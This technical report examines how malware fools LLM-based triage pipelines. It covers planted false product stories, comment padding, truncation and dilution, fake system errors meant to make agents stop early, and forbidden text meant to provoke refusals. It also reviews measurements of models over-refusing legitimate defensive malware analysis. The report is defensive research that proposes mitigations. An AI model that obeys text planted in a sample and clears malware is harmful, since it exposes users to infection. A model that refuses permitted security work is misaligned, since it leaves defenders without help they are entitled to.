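The Windows downgrades are much less certain than the benign verdicts. Choi and colleagues report that GPT downgraded 71% of the files from malicious and Claude downgraded 43%. But the 35 files were those that Gemini had called malicious before the attack. GPT or Claude might have called some of them suspicious from the start, and those files would not have been downgraded.

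Some of the files counted as downgrades seem to have been called suspicious before the story was added. The paper's table of confidence scores lists nine files that GPT called suspicious both before and after. If all nine are among the 35 files, the story changed at most 16 of GPT's 25 counted downgrades. GPT would then have called at most 26 of the files malicious beforehand, and the attack success rate, counting any drop from malicious to a lower verdict as a success, would be at most 62%. The table also lists one such file for Claude, so at most 14 of Claude's 15 counted downgrades would be real.

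Even these limits are uncertain, because the same column lists one file that Gemini called suspicious both times, although the set should contain only files that Gemini had called malicious. Either the table includes files from outside the 35 or it contains a mistake. Publishing each model's own verdicts on the unmodified files would resolve this.

The effect of a real downgrade from malicious to suspicious depends on the pipeline's routing rules. If the pipeline holds suspicious files for an analyst, the malware is still contained, though it may wait longer for review because analysts usually start with the files marked malicious. If the pipeline blocks only malicious files and lets suspicious ones run while they await review, the downgrade is nearly as useful to the attacker as a benign verdict.

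Confidence also fell in some cases where the verdict stayed the same. GPT's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by 0.074 for the 10 files it called malicious both times and by 0.068 for the nine it called suspicious both times. Claude's average fell by only 0.019 over 20 files, and Gemini's did not change on the four files it still called malicious. Each model's scores are compared with its own earlier scores, so Gemini's baseline does not distort these comparisons. In a pipeline that blocks automatically at 0.9, GPT's drop could move a file scored 0.95 into the analysts' queue, while Claude's would seldom change the outcome. The study did not check any of these scores against how often the verdicts were right.

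Choi and colleagues describe Gemini's 16 benign verdicts as changes from malicious, but they do not publish the verdicts on the unmodified Linux files. If Gemini called fewer than 40 of those unmodified files malicious, the success rate among the files it originally detected would be higher than the reported 40%. The missing baseline hardly matters for GPT and Claude, which still called 39 and 37 of the 40 files malicious with the story in place.

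Choi and colleagues think the story worked less well on Linux because it fit those programs less well. The Windows samples did many things that the claimed product might also do, while the Linux ones looked more like malware for taking over routers and other connected devices. This is plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways, and the study did not test stories that fit better or worse on the same malware.

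All of these results come from one call per file. Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of language model and reasoning setting for security work, and treats consistency as a factor for teams to weigh along with efficacy, speed and cost. When Choi and colleagues repeated the Gemini test in a later experiment, they got 29 benign verdicts instead of 30. The total therefore looks stable, but measuring how much individual verdicts vary would require repeated runs on both versions of every file. No repeat test is available for the smaller shifts in GPT and Claude.

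### Telling the model to be sceptical

In the later experiment, Choi and colleagues tested a simple defence. They changed the system prompt, the defender's standing instructions to the model, to say that the attacker controls strings, section names and metadata, and that a file's claims about itself need verification. The new prompt did not mention false product stories, so it was not written for this attack. They ran the old and new prompts at the same time on the same version of Gemini and the same 35 modified files.

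| Verdict on the modified files | Ordinary prompt | Sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Unknown or suspicious | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because 14 files were classified as benign under the ordinary prompt but not the sceptical one, and none the other way round. Adding a sceptical prompt takes little effort, but 15 of the 35 malicious files (43%) were still classified as benign with it.

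The study also included no harmless files, so the prompt's effect on false alarms is unknown. A prompt that made the model call every file suspicious would have produced no benign verdicts, the best possible result in this test, but it would be useless in practice. Legitimate products also contain vendor names and descriptions, so a model that distrusts all such text may flag more of these products.

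One likely reason for the remaining failures is that the prompt told Gemini to verify claims, but the extracted evidence had no field showing whether a claim was true. Gemini could only compare the story with the file's other text, which the attacker also controls, or with information about the product from its training.

### Checking claims outside the model

Choi and colleagues therefore propose, as their next step, that ordinary software check what it can before the model sees the file. If a Windows program names a well-known company as its maker, a tool can verify the digital signature, compare the signer with the named company, and compare the file with records of the company's real products. The model would then receive the claim with a label such as verified, unverified or contradicted. A description written by the malware author might persuade a model, but it cannot change the result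 of a signature check.

This is a practical use of provenance. The defender could go further and enforce a rule, outside the model, that unverified claims never count towards a benign verdict.

Choi and colleagues have not tested any of this, because their extraction tools do not produce the verified fields. A valid signature also identifies only the signer and does not show that the program is safe. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a supposed recipe finder that installed a backdoor. The installer was signed with a certificate issued to a named company, which has since been revoked. A signature check could have confirmed the company's name even though the program was harmful.

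A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Small developers and open-source projects often release unsigned programs, so treating every unsigned file as malicious would cause many false alarms. Linux programs usually carry no built-in signature. For those, Choi and colleagues suggest checking records of which software package a file came from, where they exist. Malware that arrives by itself may have no such records.

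A signature also cannot verify a claim about what code does. If text in a script describes it as a harmless calculation, a person or a program has to read the code to check. External checks would therefore help most against false stories that use a real product's identity, as the one in ALIBI did.

An ordinary antivirus scanner does not interpret the planted story, but the change to the file can still cause it to miss malware. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 Windows samples before modification and missed 10 of those 39 afterwards. Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to changes in the file features that Defender's detection rules use. If a pipeline relied on Defender to catch Gemini's mistakes, the same modification could have caused both to miss the malware.

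### Can defenders find the planted text?

Fetterman is more optimistic about detection, arguing that planted text must always be plaintext and is therefore "always detectable". Text can indeed influence a model only if the model receives it in a form it can read, and the defender can inspect the whole prompt before the model does. But the defender may still fail to recognise the planted text as hostile.

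Commands addressed to an AI tool are the easiest planted text to recognize, since few ordinary programs contain any. Exact copies of FRUITSHELL's comment are the easiest of these. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the Talos toolkit for hunting malware that uses or targets AI. The toolkit has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

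A false product description in malware can look like those in legitimate programs and need not address an AI tool, so a filter for messages to AI tools would likely miss it. The 84 samples came from a search for text aimed at AI tools. They show that malware authors are trying to influence AI analysis, but not how often malware contains false descriptions without such a message.

A prompt filter that scans only the original file would miss packed or encrypted text, while one placed directly before the model, and applied to every later tool result, could still catch it. A bulletin by Ankura (2026) on malicious extensions for AI agents offers a loose parallel. In most of the tests it summarises, code that stayed disguised until it ran got past security scanners. Those tests used harmful code rather than text written for a model, so they don't show how often a prompt filter would fail.

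A filter is still worth having because a match is useful evidence, which would be lost if the filter deleted the text and the analysis continued. Blocking every match automatically would block some legitimate software, since an application built on a language model contains instructions for that model, and a security tool may contain examples of planted commands in its detection rules. Sending matches to an analyst preserves the evidence without automatically blocking such software.

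Fetterman also advises building AI tools so that they always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as instruction. This is the right rule for commands, but Gemini could have followed it and still cleared the 30 files in ALIBI, because the false story worked as evidence.

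## Truncated analysis of large or deceptive samples

In the ALIBI experiment, Gemini received everything the pipeline had extracted and still cleared most of the malware. A pipeline can also clear malware because the model never examined the malicious code. This failure, called truncation, often happens by accident because many ordinary programs are too large for one prompt. A malware author can also cause it by padding a file or tricking an agent into stopping early.

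A model that has read only a quarter of InvoiceView.exe could accurately describe that part as an invoice viewer and call the whole file benign. The defender has to check the logs to find out what was missing, and each of the five common causes of truncation leaves a different trace in them.

| Cause | What goes missing | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline cuts the input to fit | Text past the limit, or whatever the selection rule ranked lowest | More tokens extracted than sent; prompt length at or near the limit |
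| An extraction tool drops evidence | Functions it could not decompile, or parts of the file it could not parse | Warnings, error codes or timeouts in the tool's log; nothing odd in the model's |
| Chunk summaries lose detail | A finding that one stage left out of the text it passed on | Every chunk marked as read, but a detail in one stage is absent from the next |
| The reply reaches its token limit | The end of the explanation, and sometimes the verdict | A stop reason from the provider showing that the reply hit the limit |
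| An agent stops early | Functions or files it never opened | A normal finish, with budget left and relevant items unopened |

Truncation at the reply limit is the easiest kind to detect, because providers commonly return a stop reason with each reply, but the pipeline has to check it. Otherwise, if the reply format puts the verdict first, the parser can accept a valid "benign" from a reply that hit the limit before its explanation reached the suspicious code.

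Extraction losses are easy to overlook. ESET, a security company, warned in September 2026 that pipelines could truncate oddly structured files or parse only part of them. Suppose the decompiler recovers 6,000 of the 9,000 functions in InvoiceView.exe and the model reads all 6,000. A log that starts from the decompiler's output would show 100% coverage, even though the model read only 67% of the program's functions. Comparing the recovered functions with the amount of executable code in the file would reveal the gap.

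Summarizing can lose important details even when a model processes every function. If one chunk is summarized as "reads browser settings" when the code reads saved passwords, the model that writes the final verdict can't detect the error because it receives only the summaries. Nobody can trace the mistake unless the pipeline keeps the intermediate summaries.

### Truncation and dilution

Dilution occurs when a model receives an entire file but misses a small amount of malicious code because far more harmless code surrounds it. Like truncation, dilution lowers detection rates as files get larger, so a graph of detection rate against file size doesn't show which one occurred. A larger context window helps if the pipeline was cutting off the malicious code, but not if the model received that code and overlooked it.

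An evaluator can measure the effects of dilution and truncation with three versions of the same sample. The first contains the malicious code and little else, the second adds harmless code but still fits in the prompt, and the third is so large that the pipeline cuts out the malicious part. Dilution accounts for a drop in detection from the first version to the second, and truncation accounts for a further drop from the second to the third. This works only if the evaluator knows where the malicious code is and checks whether it was in each prompt.

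### Cloudflare's test on 100 scripts

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its servers and uses an automated pipeline to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers found a Worker padded with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the experiment that followed.

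The researchers took 100 scripts that Cloudflare's production rules had blocked as malicious or abusive: 52 for phishing, 35 for proxying or tunnelling traffic, seven for file hosting and six for streaming abuse. They made 23 versions of each script, planting up to 1,000 comments in one of five languages at random between statements. Seven models, three flagship and four cheaper and faster, then judged each version malicious or benign. Cloudflare did not name the models, so readers cannot tell which have since been replaced.

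In an earlier round of 2,700 calls, the models received only 2,000-token excerpts. In the main experiment, each model received as much of the script as fit in its context window. The table gives detection rates pooled across models.

| Script size | Scripts | No planted comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
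| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Detection was near 100% for samples below 500 KB and between 12% and 18% for those above 3 MB. The planted comments made little difference by comparison. Cloudflare concluded that hiding malicious code in large libraries works better than trying to persuade the model, and attributed this to both truncation and dilution.

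The figures for scripts over 3 MB do not distinguish between these two causes, because those scripts were too long for every model. The models' limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. Cloudflare says that even models with 2.8 MB windows missed malicious code surrounded by harmless library code, but it does not report how often the missed code was in the prompt. Separate results for each model on the 10 scripts of 1 to 3 MB would show how much a larger window helped, because the largest could hold most or all of each script, while the smallest could hold at most 38%. Cloudflare published only the pooled rate for those scripts.

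Size may also be confounded with script type. Cloudflare did not break down the size groups by type, and the largest group could include more scripts that models struggle to recognise as abuse at any length. For example, a tunnelling script may break a hosting company's rules but look like an ordinary networking tool. Testing the same malicious code at several sizes would remove this problem.

The model with the smallest window, one of the cheaper four, had the highest detection rate on the unmodified scripts, at 90%, so reading less did not always mean missing more. Only 67 of the 100 scripts were under 3 MB, so it must have flagged at least about 23 of the largest 33 after reading no more than an eighth of each. It might have recognised something in the part it received, or it might flag almost any long script. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so its results do not show which explanation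 is right, or how many false alarms came with the near-perfect detection of small scripts.

Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but running seven models on 23 versions of each of 100 scripts should produce 16,100. It also counts 789 usable verdicts on the unmodified scripts, when seven models would give at most 700. Both totals fit eight runs per version of each script, so the pooled rates may include an eighth model or a second run of one of the seven.

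### Did the planted comments work?

Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up. Detection was 67.3% with no comments and 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% at 1–10% and to about 98–99% above 25%. According to Cloudflare, a few safety claims nudge a model towards a "benign" verdict, while a great many look like fraud.

File size could produce much of the same pattern. Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a 5 MB script than of a 20 KB one, so the group with under 1% comments probably contains many of the large scripts that models missed anyway. If 55% of a group were scripts over 3 MB and the rest were under 500 KB, the detection rates for unmodified scripts would predict a score of about 53%, even with no planted comments.

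Comparing scripts of similar size removes most of this effect. Within the size groups, adding 20 comments changed detection by between −7.2 and +4.9 percentage points, and the biggest drop was in a group of only three scripts. Average detection across the seven models fell only from 68.0% to 67.4%, but the model with the smallest window fell from 90% to 67%. A few planted claims may therefore work well against a particular model, but the experiment provides little evidence that models in general are vulnerable to sparse comments.

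The evidence that many comments raise suspicion is better. With 1,000 comments, detection rose for five of the seven models, and the average reached 74.6%. One of the cheaper models went from 65% to 91%. The comments' language also affected some models; one model's detection rate was 14 points higher with Russian comments than with English ones. Small scripts still inflate the 99% figure, because 1,000 comments fill more of a small file and the models already detected nearly all the small scripts.

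At this volume, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals. Cloudflare excluded malformed responses from the rates grouped by comment share, so the 99% covers only runs with a usable verdict. A fail-open pipeline would have released the scripts in the excluded runs.

### Covering a 3 MB file

Suppose a 3 MB script reaches a pipeline that can send the model 200,000 tokens of code per call. At four bytes a token, the script comes to about 750,000 tokens, so

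coverage = 200,000 / 750,000 = 27%

This is the share of the whole file. Coverage of the malicious code could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on where that code is. If the pipeline always reads from the beginning, the malware's author can put the code past the point where it stops reading.

Four bytes per token is also a high estimate for dense code. Cloudflare does not give its context windows in tokens, but its limits of 376 KB and 2.8 MB would match windows of 128,000 and one million tokens at slightly under three bytes per token. At three bytes per token, the 3 MB script would be a million tokens long and coverage would fall to 20%.

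Splitting the script into chunks solves the coverage problem. At four bytes a token, four chunks of up to 200,000 tokens would just hold it, and a fifth leaves room for neighbouring chunks to overlap, so that the pipeline is less likely to separate code that belongs together. The price is more false alarms. Under the most-severe-wins rule, if the model wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and the errors are independent, then

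false-alarm rate per harmless file = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

On 10,000 harmless scripts of this size, the pipeline would raise about 960 false alarms, compared with 200 if the model made one call per script at the same error rate per call. It would also process at least 750,000 tokens per script instead of 200,000.

Errors on chunks of the same file are probably not fully independent. For example, an unusual coding style may mislead the model in all five chunks but cause only one false alarm for the file. The false-alarm rate for whole files could therefore range from 2%, if the errors always occur together, to 10%, if they never do. A team can measure this rate by running complete harmless files through the pipeline.

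Real samples can be large. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that lets a panel of language models choose its next action, is 16.4 MB, according to Help Net Security. The decompiled code will not be the same size as the file, so a pipeline has to count tokens after extraction.

Sandbox logs can also exceed a model's input limit. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) notes that a malware benchmark built on sandbox reports needs up to 128,000 tokens for a full prompt and about 32,000 for a shortened one. The small models in that study were trained on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens, so the researchers left the benchmark out instead of scoring the models on truncated reports. A pipeline could likewise return "unknown" when a log is too long for its model.

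### Fake errors in macOS.Gaslight

An agent can read a large file piece by piece, so a small context window need not limit how much of the file it covers. However, the agent also decides when to stop reading. *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026), from SentinelLABS, the research unit of the security company SentinelOne, describes malware that appears designed to influence that decision.

Gaslight is a backdoor for Apple computers. It gives its operator a command line on the victim's machine and carries a script that can steal browser data and a copy of the login keychain, where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned attacks. The program also contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 KB in total, formatted like those an analysis tool might send to its model.

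Some of the messages report an expired session, a lack of memory or disk space, or repeated failed operations. Others are false security warnings. SentinelLABS concludes that the aim is to make an agent abort, truncate or refuse its analysis. Real error messages and text from the sample both appear in the model's context, so a model that mistakes the sample's text for a real error may end early an analysis that was running normally.

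At four bytes a token, the 3.5 KB of messages is under 900 tokens, far too little to fill a modern context window, so any effect would have to come from their content. ESET describes a JavaScript package that relied on volume instead. Its main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to exhaust the model's context window.

Neither report measures whether the trick worked. SentinelLABS's analysis shows what Gaslight's developers intended, but it includes no test on a model and no success rate. Antivirus engines on VirusTotal had not detected the sample when SentinelLABS wrote about it, but these were static engines, so their failure is not evidence of how a language model would respond. Fetterman reported a 35% success rate for the best planted text, but that figure came from a survey of other malware families, not from a test of Gaslight.

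Such a test would need two copies of the program, one with the messages and one with the messages replaced by harmless text of the same length. Running an agent many times on both would show whether the messages make it stop sooner, open fewer functions or miss the password theft. The logs would also show whether the agent gave an error that never occurred as its reason for stopping.

### Remedies and their costs

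The first step is to report coverage with every verdict. A pipeline can record how much of the file its tools parsed, how much text they extracted, how much of that text the model received and, for an agent, which functions it opened. A "malicious" verdict can be sound at 5% coverage, because one function that steals passwords is enough to make a file malicious, but the routing rules should change a "benign" verdict at that coverage to "unknown".

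This rule would lengthen the queue, because many large programs are harmless. If 10% of 100,000 harmless files were too large to cover, 10,000 of them would go for another check. Coverage reporting also can't detect dilution, because the log would correctly show that the model received the whole file.

Removing known library code helps with both problems. If 2.7 MB of the 3 MB script is a standard library, the remaining 300 KB is about 75,000 tokens, which fits in one call and has much less harmless code surrounding any malicious part. The pipeline has to compare the code itself with a trusted copy, because anyone can give a file a library's name. Exact matching is safest, but developers' build tools often compress and rewrite library code, so many real libraries won't match. Looser matching removes more library code, but it could also remove a library function with a few malicious lines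 added.

Cloudflare recommends that the pipeline keep a script's functional code and cut boilerplate and library code first. It also recommends deleting comments before analysis. Deleting them takes little compute and removes the kind of text Cloudflare tested, but false claims can survive in strings and names. The pipeline should record that the comments were there before deleting them.

Two of Cloudflare's other suggestions have less obvious drawbacks. Replacing variable names with neutral ones is meant to keep friendly names from swaying the model. In SRE-Bench, however, removing names cut the weakest four models' scores by at least half, so a team using a cheap model could lose more than it gains. Cloudflare also suggests asking narrow questions, such as whether a script is phishing, instead of whether it is abusive. Asking four such questions about each of five chunks takes 20 calls.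 If each call has a 2% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, about 33% of harmless files would trigger at least one false alarm. Cloudflare says narrow questions give better results, but it published no measurements for any of its recommendations.

A pipeline can also use ordinary software to search the entire file for network connections, access to password stores and code that unpacks hidden data, then give the model the code around each match. This takes far less computation than having a model read everything, and the position of the malicious code no longer matters. According to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), when a scanner sends the beginning of a file to a model, text placed there may derail the model, but string extraction, static detection rules and behavioural rules still work. However, someone has to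 choose what to search for, and the search may miss encrypted strings or return thousands of matches in a large harmless program.

The pipeline should guard against fake errors like Gaslight's by taking the session's status only from the runtime, the software that runs the agent and its tools. The runtime can detect when a session has expired or a tool has run out of memory. If the agent stops because of an error that the runtime never recorded, the pipeline can restart the analysis or mark it incomplete. The pipeline can also reject a "benign" verdict if the agent has not opened certain items, such as the program's entry point and every function that makes a network connection.

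Many tools print errors in the same output as their results, so developers have to pass the two to the agent separately to keep text from a sample out of the status field. Required checks make the agent spend time and money on harmless files that it could have cleared sooner. SentinelLABS also recommends being prepared to withhold hostile content from the model. That would block Gaslight's messages, but it would also remove any useful evidence in that content.

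A benchmark score can make leaving material out look safer than it is. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason and colleagues, 2025) includes both full and shortened versions of its long sandbox reports in its prompts. If a model did equally well on both, the shortening would have removed little that it needed for those questions. But the malware's writers were presumably not trying to hide evidence in the part that the benchmark cuts. A language model also wrote the questions from the reports, which may favour prominent details that survive shortening. A malware author who can guess a pipeline's filtering rules can try to put the evidence in the part it discards. To test for that, an evaluator has to move the malicious behaviour into the discarded part and run the pipeline again.

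## Refusal to analyse a sample

A safety filter can also leave a pipeline without a verdict. Ordinary malware analysis can trigger a refusal because it resembles a request for help with an attack. A malware author can also trigger one deliberately by planting material on a subject that models decline to discuss.

### How a refusal becomes a clean result

| Kind of refusal | What happened | What the pipeline receives | How the file can end up marked clean |
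|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The model's training led it to decline | A normal reply with an apology where the verdict should be | The parser finds no verdict and leaves the field empty |
| Block by the provider | A separate classifier stopped the request or cut off the reply | An error, an empty reply or a fragment | The error handler records zero findings |
| Account restriction | The provider limited or suspended the account | A permission error for every file | The pipeline skips the model stage until someone notices |
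| Partial answer | The model described the harmless parts and left out the dangerous one | A complete report in the right format | The parser accepts the verdict as usual |

A classifier, here meaning a safety filter that runs alongside the model, can block harmless work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Helton received an API error about triggering restrictions on cyber content. A person can read that message and rephrase the question, but an automated pipeline may treat it like a network fault, retry a few times and move on to the next file.

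A default value can make a refused or blocked analysis look like a clean result. Suppose the parser starts each file with an empty list of suspicious behaviours and adds whatever the model reports. The list stays empty if the model examines a harmless file and finds nothing, but also if a classifier blocks the analysis of InvoiceView.exe, so the database shows zero findings for both. Developers can prevent this by storing each run's status (completed, refused, blocked or failed) separately from the verdict, and accepting a verdict only from a completed run.

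That fix doesn't catch partial answers, because the run still completes. A report on InvoiceView.exe might describe the drawing library and the invoice display, mention that some functions "handle browser data", and omit the password theft. The coverage log would show that the model received all the code. The software search for sensitive operations, which helps with large files, can also catch this omission if the pipeline rejects any report that doesn't account for every match.

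### Safeguards that block defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured accidental refusals using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since replaced. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, but 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about reading logs. Claude refused most often (19.5%) and Llama least often (6.6%).

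The malware figure is probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with text-matching rules, and combined flat refusals, deflections and vague answers in one total. The rules looked for phrases such as "I can't help", but also for "potentially malicious", which a good malware analysis might contain. The researchers checked the rules against human judgement on 200 answers. Their agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 answers the rules marked as refusals were not refusals, while five of the other 100 were. If the same error rates applied to the malware requests, the models refused about 26% of them. The overall rate would stay near 12%, because the missed refusals would roughly cancel the false ones.

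Some of the requests were also less clearly defensive than the setting suggests. One request, which Campbell and colleagues print in full, was for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. A model that refuses to write this tool may still explain a suspicious file.

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. However, a list of such words predicted refusals only slightly better than chance. A numerical representation of each request's overall meaning predicted them much better, which suggests that the models were reacting to how closely a request resembled harmful ones. Replacing a few alarming words in a pipeline's prompt with neutral ones may therefore do little to prevent refusals, especially when the sample itself contains code for stealing passwords.

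Users who said they were authorised were refused more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% for users who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate such claims with attempts to trick them. When the researchers removed the claims from the requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The paper describes this as rephrasing refused requests. If they re-ran only those requests, some of the drop would be due to chance, because a model that refuses once may answer on the next try. Still, many pipelines open their prompt by telling the model that it is an authorised security analyst, and teams should test whether that sentence helps or hurts.

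*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 received a harmless physics simulation with misleading variable names. It refused none of five ordinary requests to deobfuscate the code, but refused all five that presented the task as security work. The scoring may overcount refusals because it treated words such as "malware" and "compromised" as signs of refusal, and a security review might use those words while clearing the file. Guzmán Lorenzo checked 10 runs from across the study by hand and found no scoring errors. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6.

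Newer models can still refuse, as GPT-6 Astra's ungraded runs in SRE-Bench showed. But few of the programs in that benchmark imitate malware, so those runs are weak evidence of how often Astra would refuse real samples. Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for current models on a stream of ordinary malware.

Safeguards that developers add around a model can also cause refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several and counted how often each caused a full or partial refusal of a safe prompt. Rule-based checks caused the most refusals. One safeguard, Self-Defend, made the model Gemma fully refuse more than half of a set of harmless prompts designed to sound unsafe. The same safeguard could behave very differently with another model, so a team that changes either one has to measure refusals again. The tests used general prompts, and malware would probably trigger such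 safeguards more often.

### Access for verified defenders

AI companies now offer to relax some safeguards for security professionals who prove who they are. Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by ordinary users and directs professionals to its Cyber Verification Program. The lowest of the programme's three tiers, Defense Access, covers malware analysis, and Anthropic accepts applications from both organisations and individuals, such as independent researchers. The higher tiers are for more offensive work, such as authorised attacks on a client's systems.

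OpenAI began piloting a similar programme in February, as described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 tuned for defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that this model refuses legitimate security work less readily than the standard one and can reverse engineer compiled programs. OpenAI (2026) lists malware analysis among the uses that trusted access covers for GPT-5.5.

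These programmes have conditions that can rule out some teams. OpenAI requires phishing-resistant accounts. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page said customers had to let the company retain their data, and its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement. A company that sends customers' files for analysis may have such an agreement because those files are confidential.

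Verification also covers only particular accounts and models. If a pipeline switches to a backup account or model that isn't covered during an outage, the refusals may return even if the samples haven't changed. Neither company appears to have published refusal rates for the same malware before and after verification, so a team should test its own samples on the account and model it plans to use. Access for cyber work may also not prevent refusals caused by planted material on an unrelated forbidden subject, since a different safeguard may block that material.

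### Files that try to provoke a refusal

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses and which brings in further malware. The script also contains a comment with material on a forbidden subject, which does nothing when the script runs. ESET concludes that the group put it there to make an AI scanner refuse before it reached the malicious code, and calls this technique GuardBreaker. The group's malware has also checked for analysis tools such as IDA, so the group was already trying to avoid inspection. The false security warnings in macOS.Gaslight may have had a similar purpose.

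A larger set of cases comes from Shai-Hulud, a supply-chain campaign that hides malicious code in software other people install. Its malware steals programmers' credentials, and some versions use them to publish more infected packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) follows the campaign from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, to PyPI, its Python equivalent. Security companies call later waves Miasma and Hades, but they draw the boundaries differently. Attribution is uncertain because a group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code on 12 May 2026, and anyone could have reused it.

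Zscaler dates the first text aimed at AI scanners to the PyPI packages of 8 June. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the source of the analysis Schneier quoted, describes a long comment at the top of the malicious JavaScript file. The comment contains fake system instructions and forbidden material, and Socket says it was designed to trigger refusals. Socket counted 471 infected package versions across the whole campaign, but this is not the number with planted text, since at least one package in the June wave did not contain the JavaScript file.

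StepSecurity (2026) describes the text in the same wave differently, as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean, and does not mention an attempt to cause a refusal. Both accounts could be right, because the comment could contain both kinds of text, and Zscaler lists two variants of the file. The difference matters for defenders because a pipeline can detect a refusal as a missing verdict and hold the file, whereas a model that follows the order returns an ordinary "clean" verdict.

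### Did the planted text work?

These reports show that attackers tried to stop AI analysis, but not that they succeeded. No public report appears to name a product that missed GuardBreaker or one of the Hades packages because of the planted text. Socket says only that the comment "can cause refusal behavior" in weak pipelines. Its report also shows its AI scanner identifying a package from the June wave, but this was the package without the JavaScript file, so the scanner's input did not include the planted comment.

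In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave several models one Shai-Hulud file containing planted forbidden material. The tests used chat services, APIs, an agent and a model running locally.

| Model | How Cohen ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every setup tested, including Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Blocked |
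| Gemini | Chat service | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek, local Qwen | Setups not broken down by model | Identified the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to identify the suspicious code before the safeguard replaced the unfinished answer with a refusal. A more capable model will not help if a separate classifier discards its output. The two Gemini results also show why a team can't test a sample in a chat window and assume that its pipeline will behave the same way.

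The test used only one file, and Cohen does not give model versions or the number of runs. Readers therefore cannot estimate refusal rates from the results or tell which of the models have been replaced. Cohen also warns that results will change as companies adjust their safeguards.

More seriously, Cohen blames the planted text for the blocks but does not report testing, as a control, a copy of the file without it. Some of the blocks might have happened anyway, because the worm steals credentials and Anthropic says its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Running both versions several times in each setup would show how many refusals the text added.

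In Guzmán Lorenzo's small tests, code that looked harmful caused Claude Opus 4.6 to refuse, but text that merely mentioned something harmful did not. In seven single runs, the model treated inert planted text, including text on forbidden subjects, as dead code or prompt injection and continued the analysis. When Guzmán Lorenzo instead added functions that resembled working malware, it refused in all three runs. The seven runs only appear to conflict with Cohen's result for Claude, because Guzmán Lorenzo planted the text in a harmless physics simulation, while Cohen's file contained real malware. The wording and probably the model version also differed.

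### One refused file under two rules

Suppose InvoiceView.exe contains material that triggers a provider's classifier, which cuts off the analysis. In a fail-open pipeline, the parser finds no suspicious behaviour to record, the routing rule treats the file as clean, and the employee opens it. The program displays an invoice and sends the saved passwords to the remote server.

In a fail-closed pipeline, the parser records "blocked by provider" and leaves the verdict empty. The routing rule sends the file for another check and prevents the employee from opening it in the meantime. A sandbox could run the program and record it reading the password store and contacting the server. The pipeline could then block the file on that evidence, without a verdict from the language model.

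The second check works best if it does not depend on the same safeguard. Cohen lists several signs of malware in the Shai-Hulud file that can be detected without a language model. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and do not need to run code, yet it ran a script during installation. It also decoded a long hidden string and executed it. A second language model from another provider might also help, since several models read the file that Claude's safeguards blocked. But that model may be worse at recognising malware, so a team should measure its accuracy before trusting a "benign" verdict from it.

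A pipeline can also remove the comments and run the same model again. If the model then completes the analysis, the comments probably caused the refusal, though rerunning the original version would help rule out chance. A "malicious" verdict from the second run is useful, but a "benign" one is not enough to release the file, because the change in outcome is a reason to suspect that someone planted text to prevent analysis.

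Holding files delays legitimate software and adds work for analysts, so teams often face pressure to put a time limit on the hold. If the file goes to the employee automatically after an hour, the pipeline still fails open. A safer limit would move the file to a different check or a more senior analyst when time runs out.

### Is a refusal a sign of malware?

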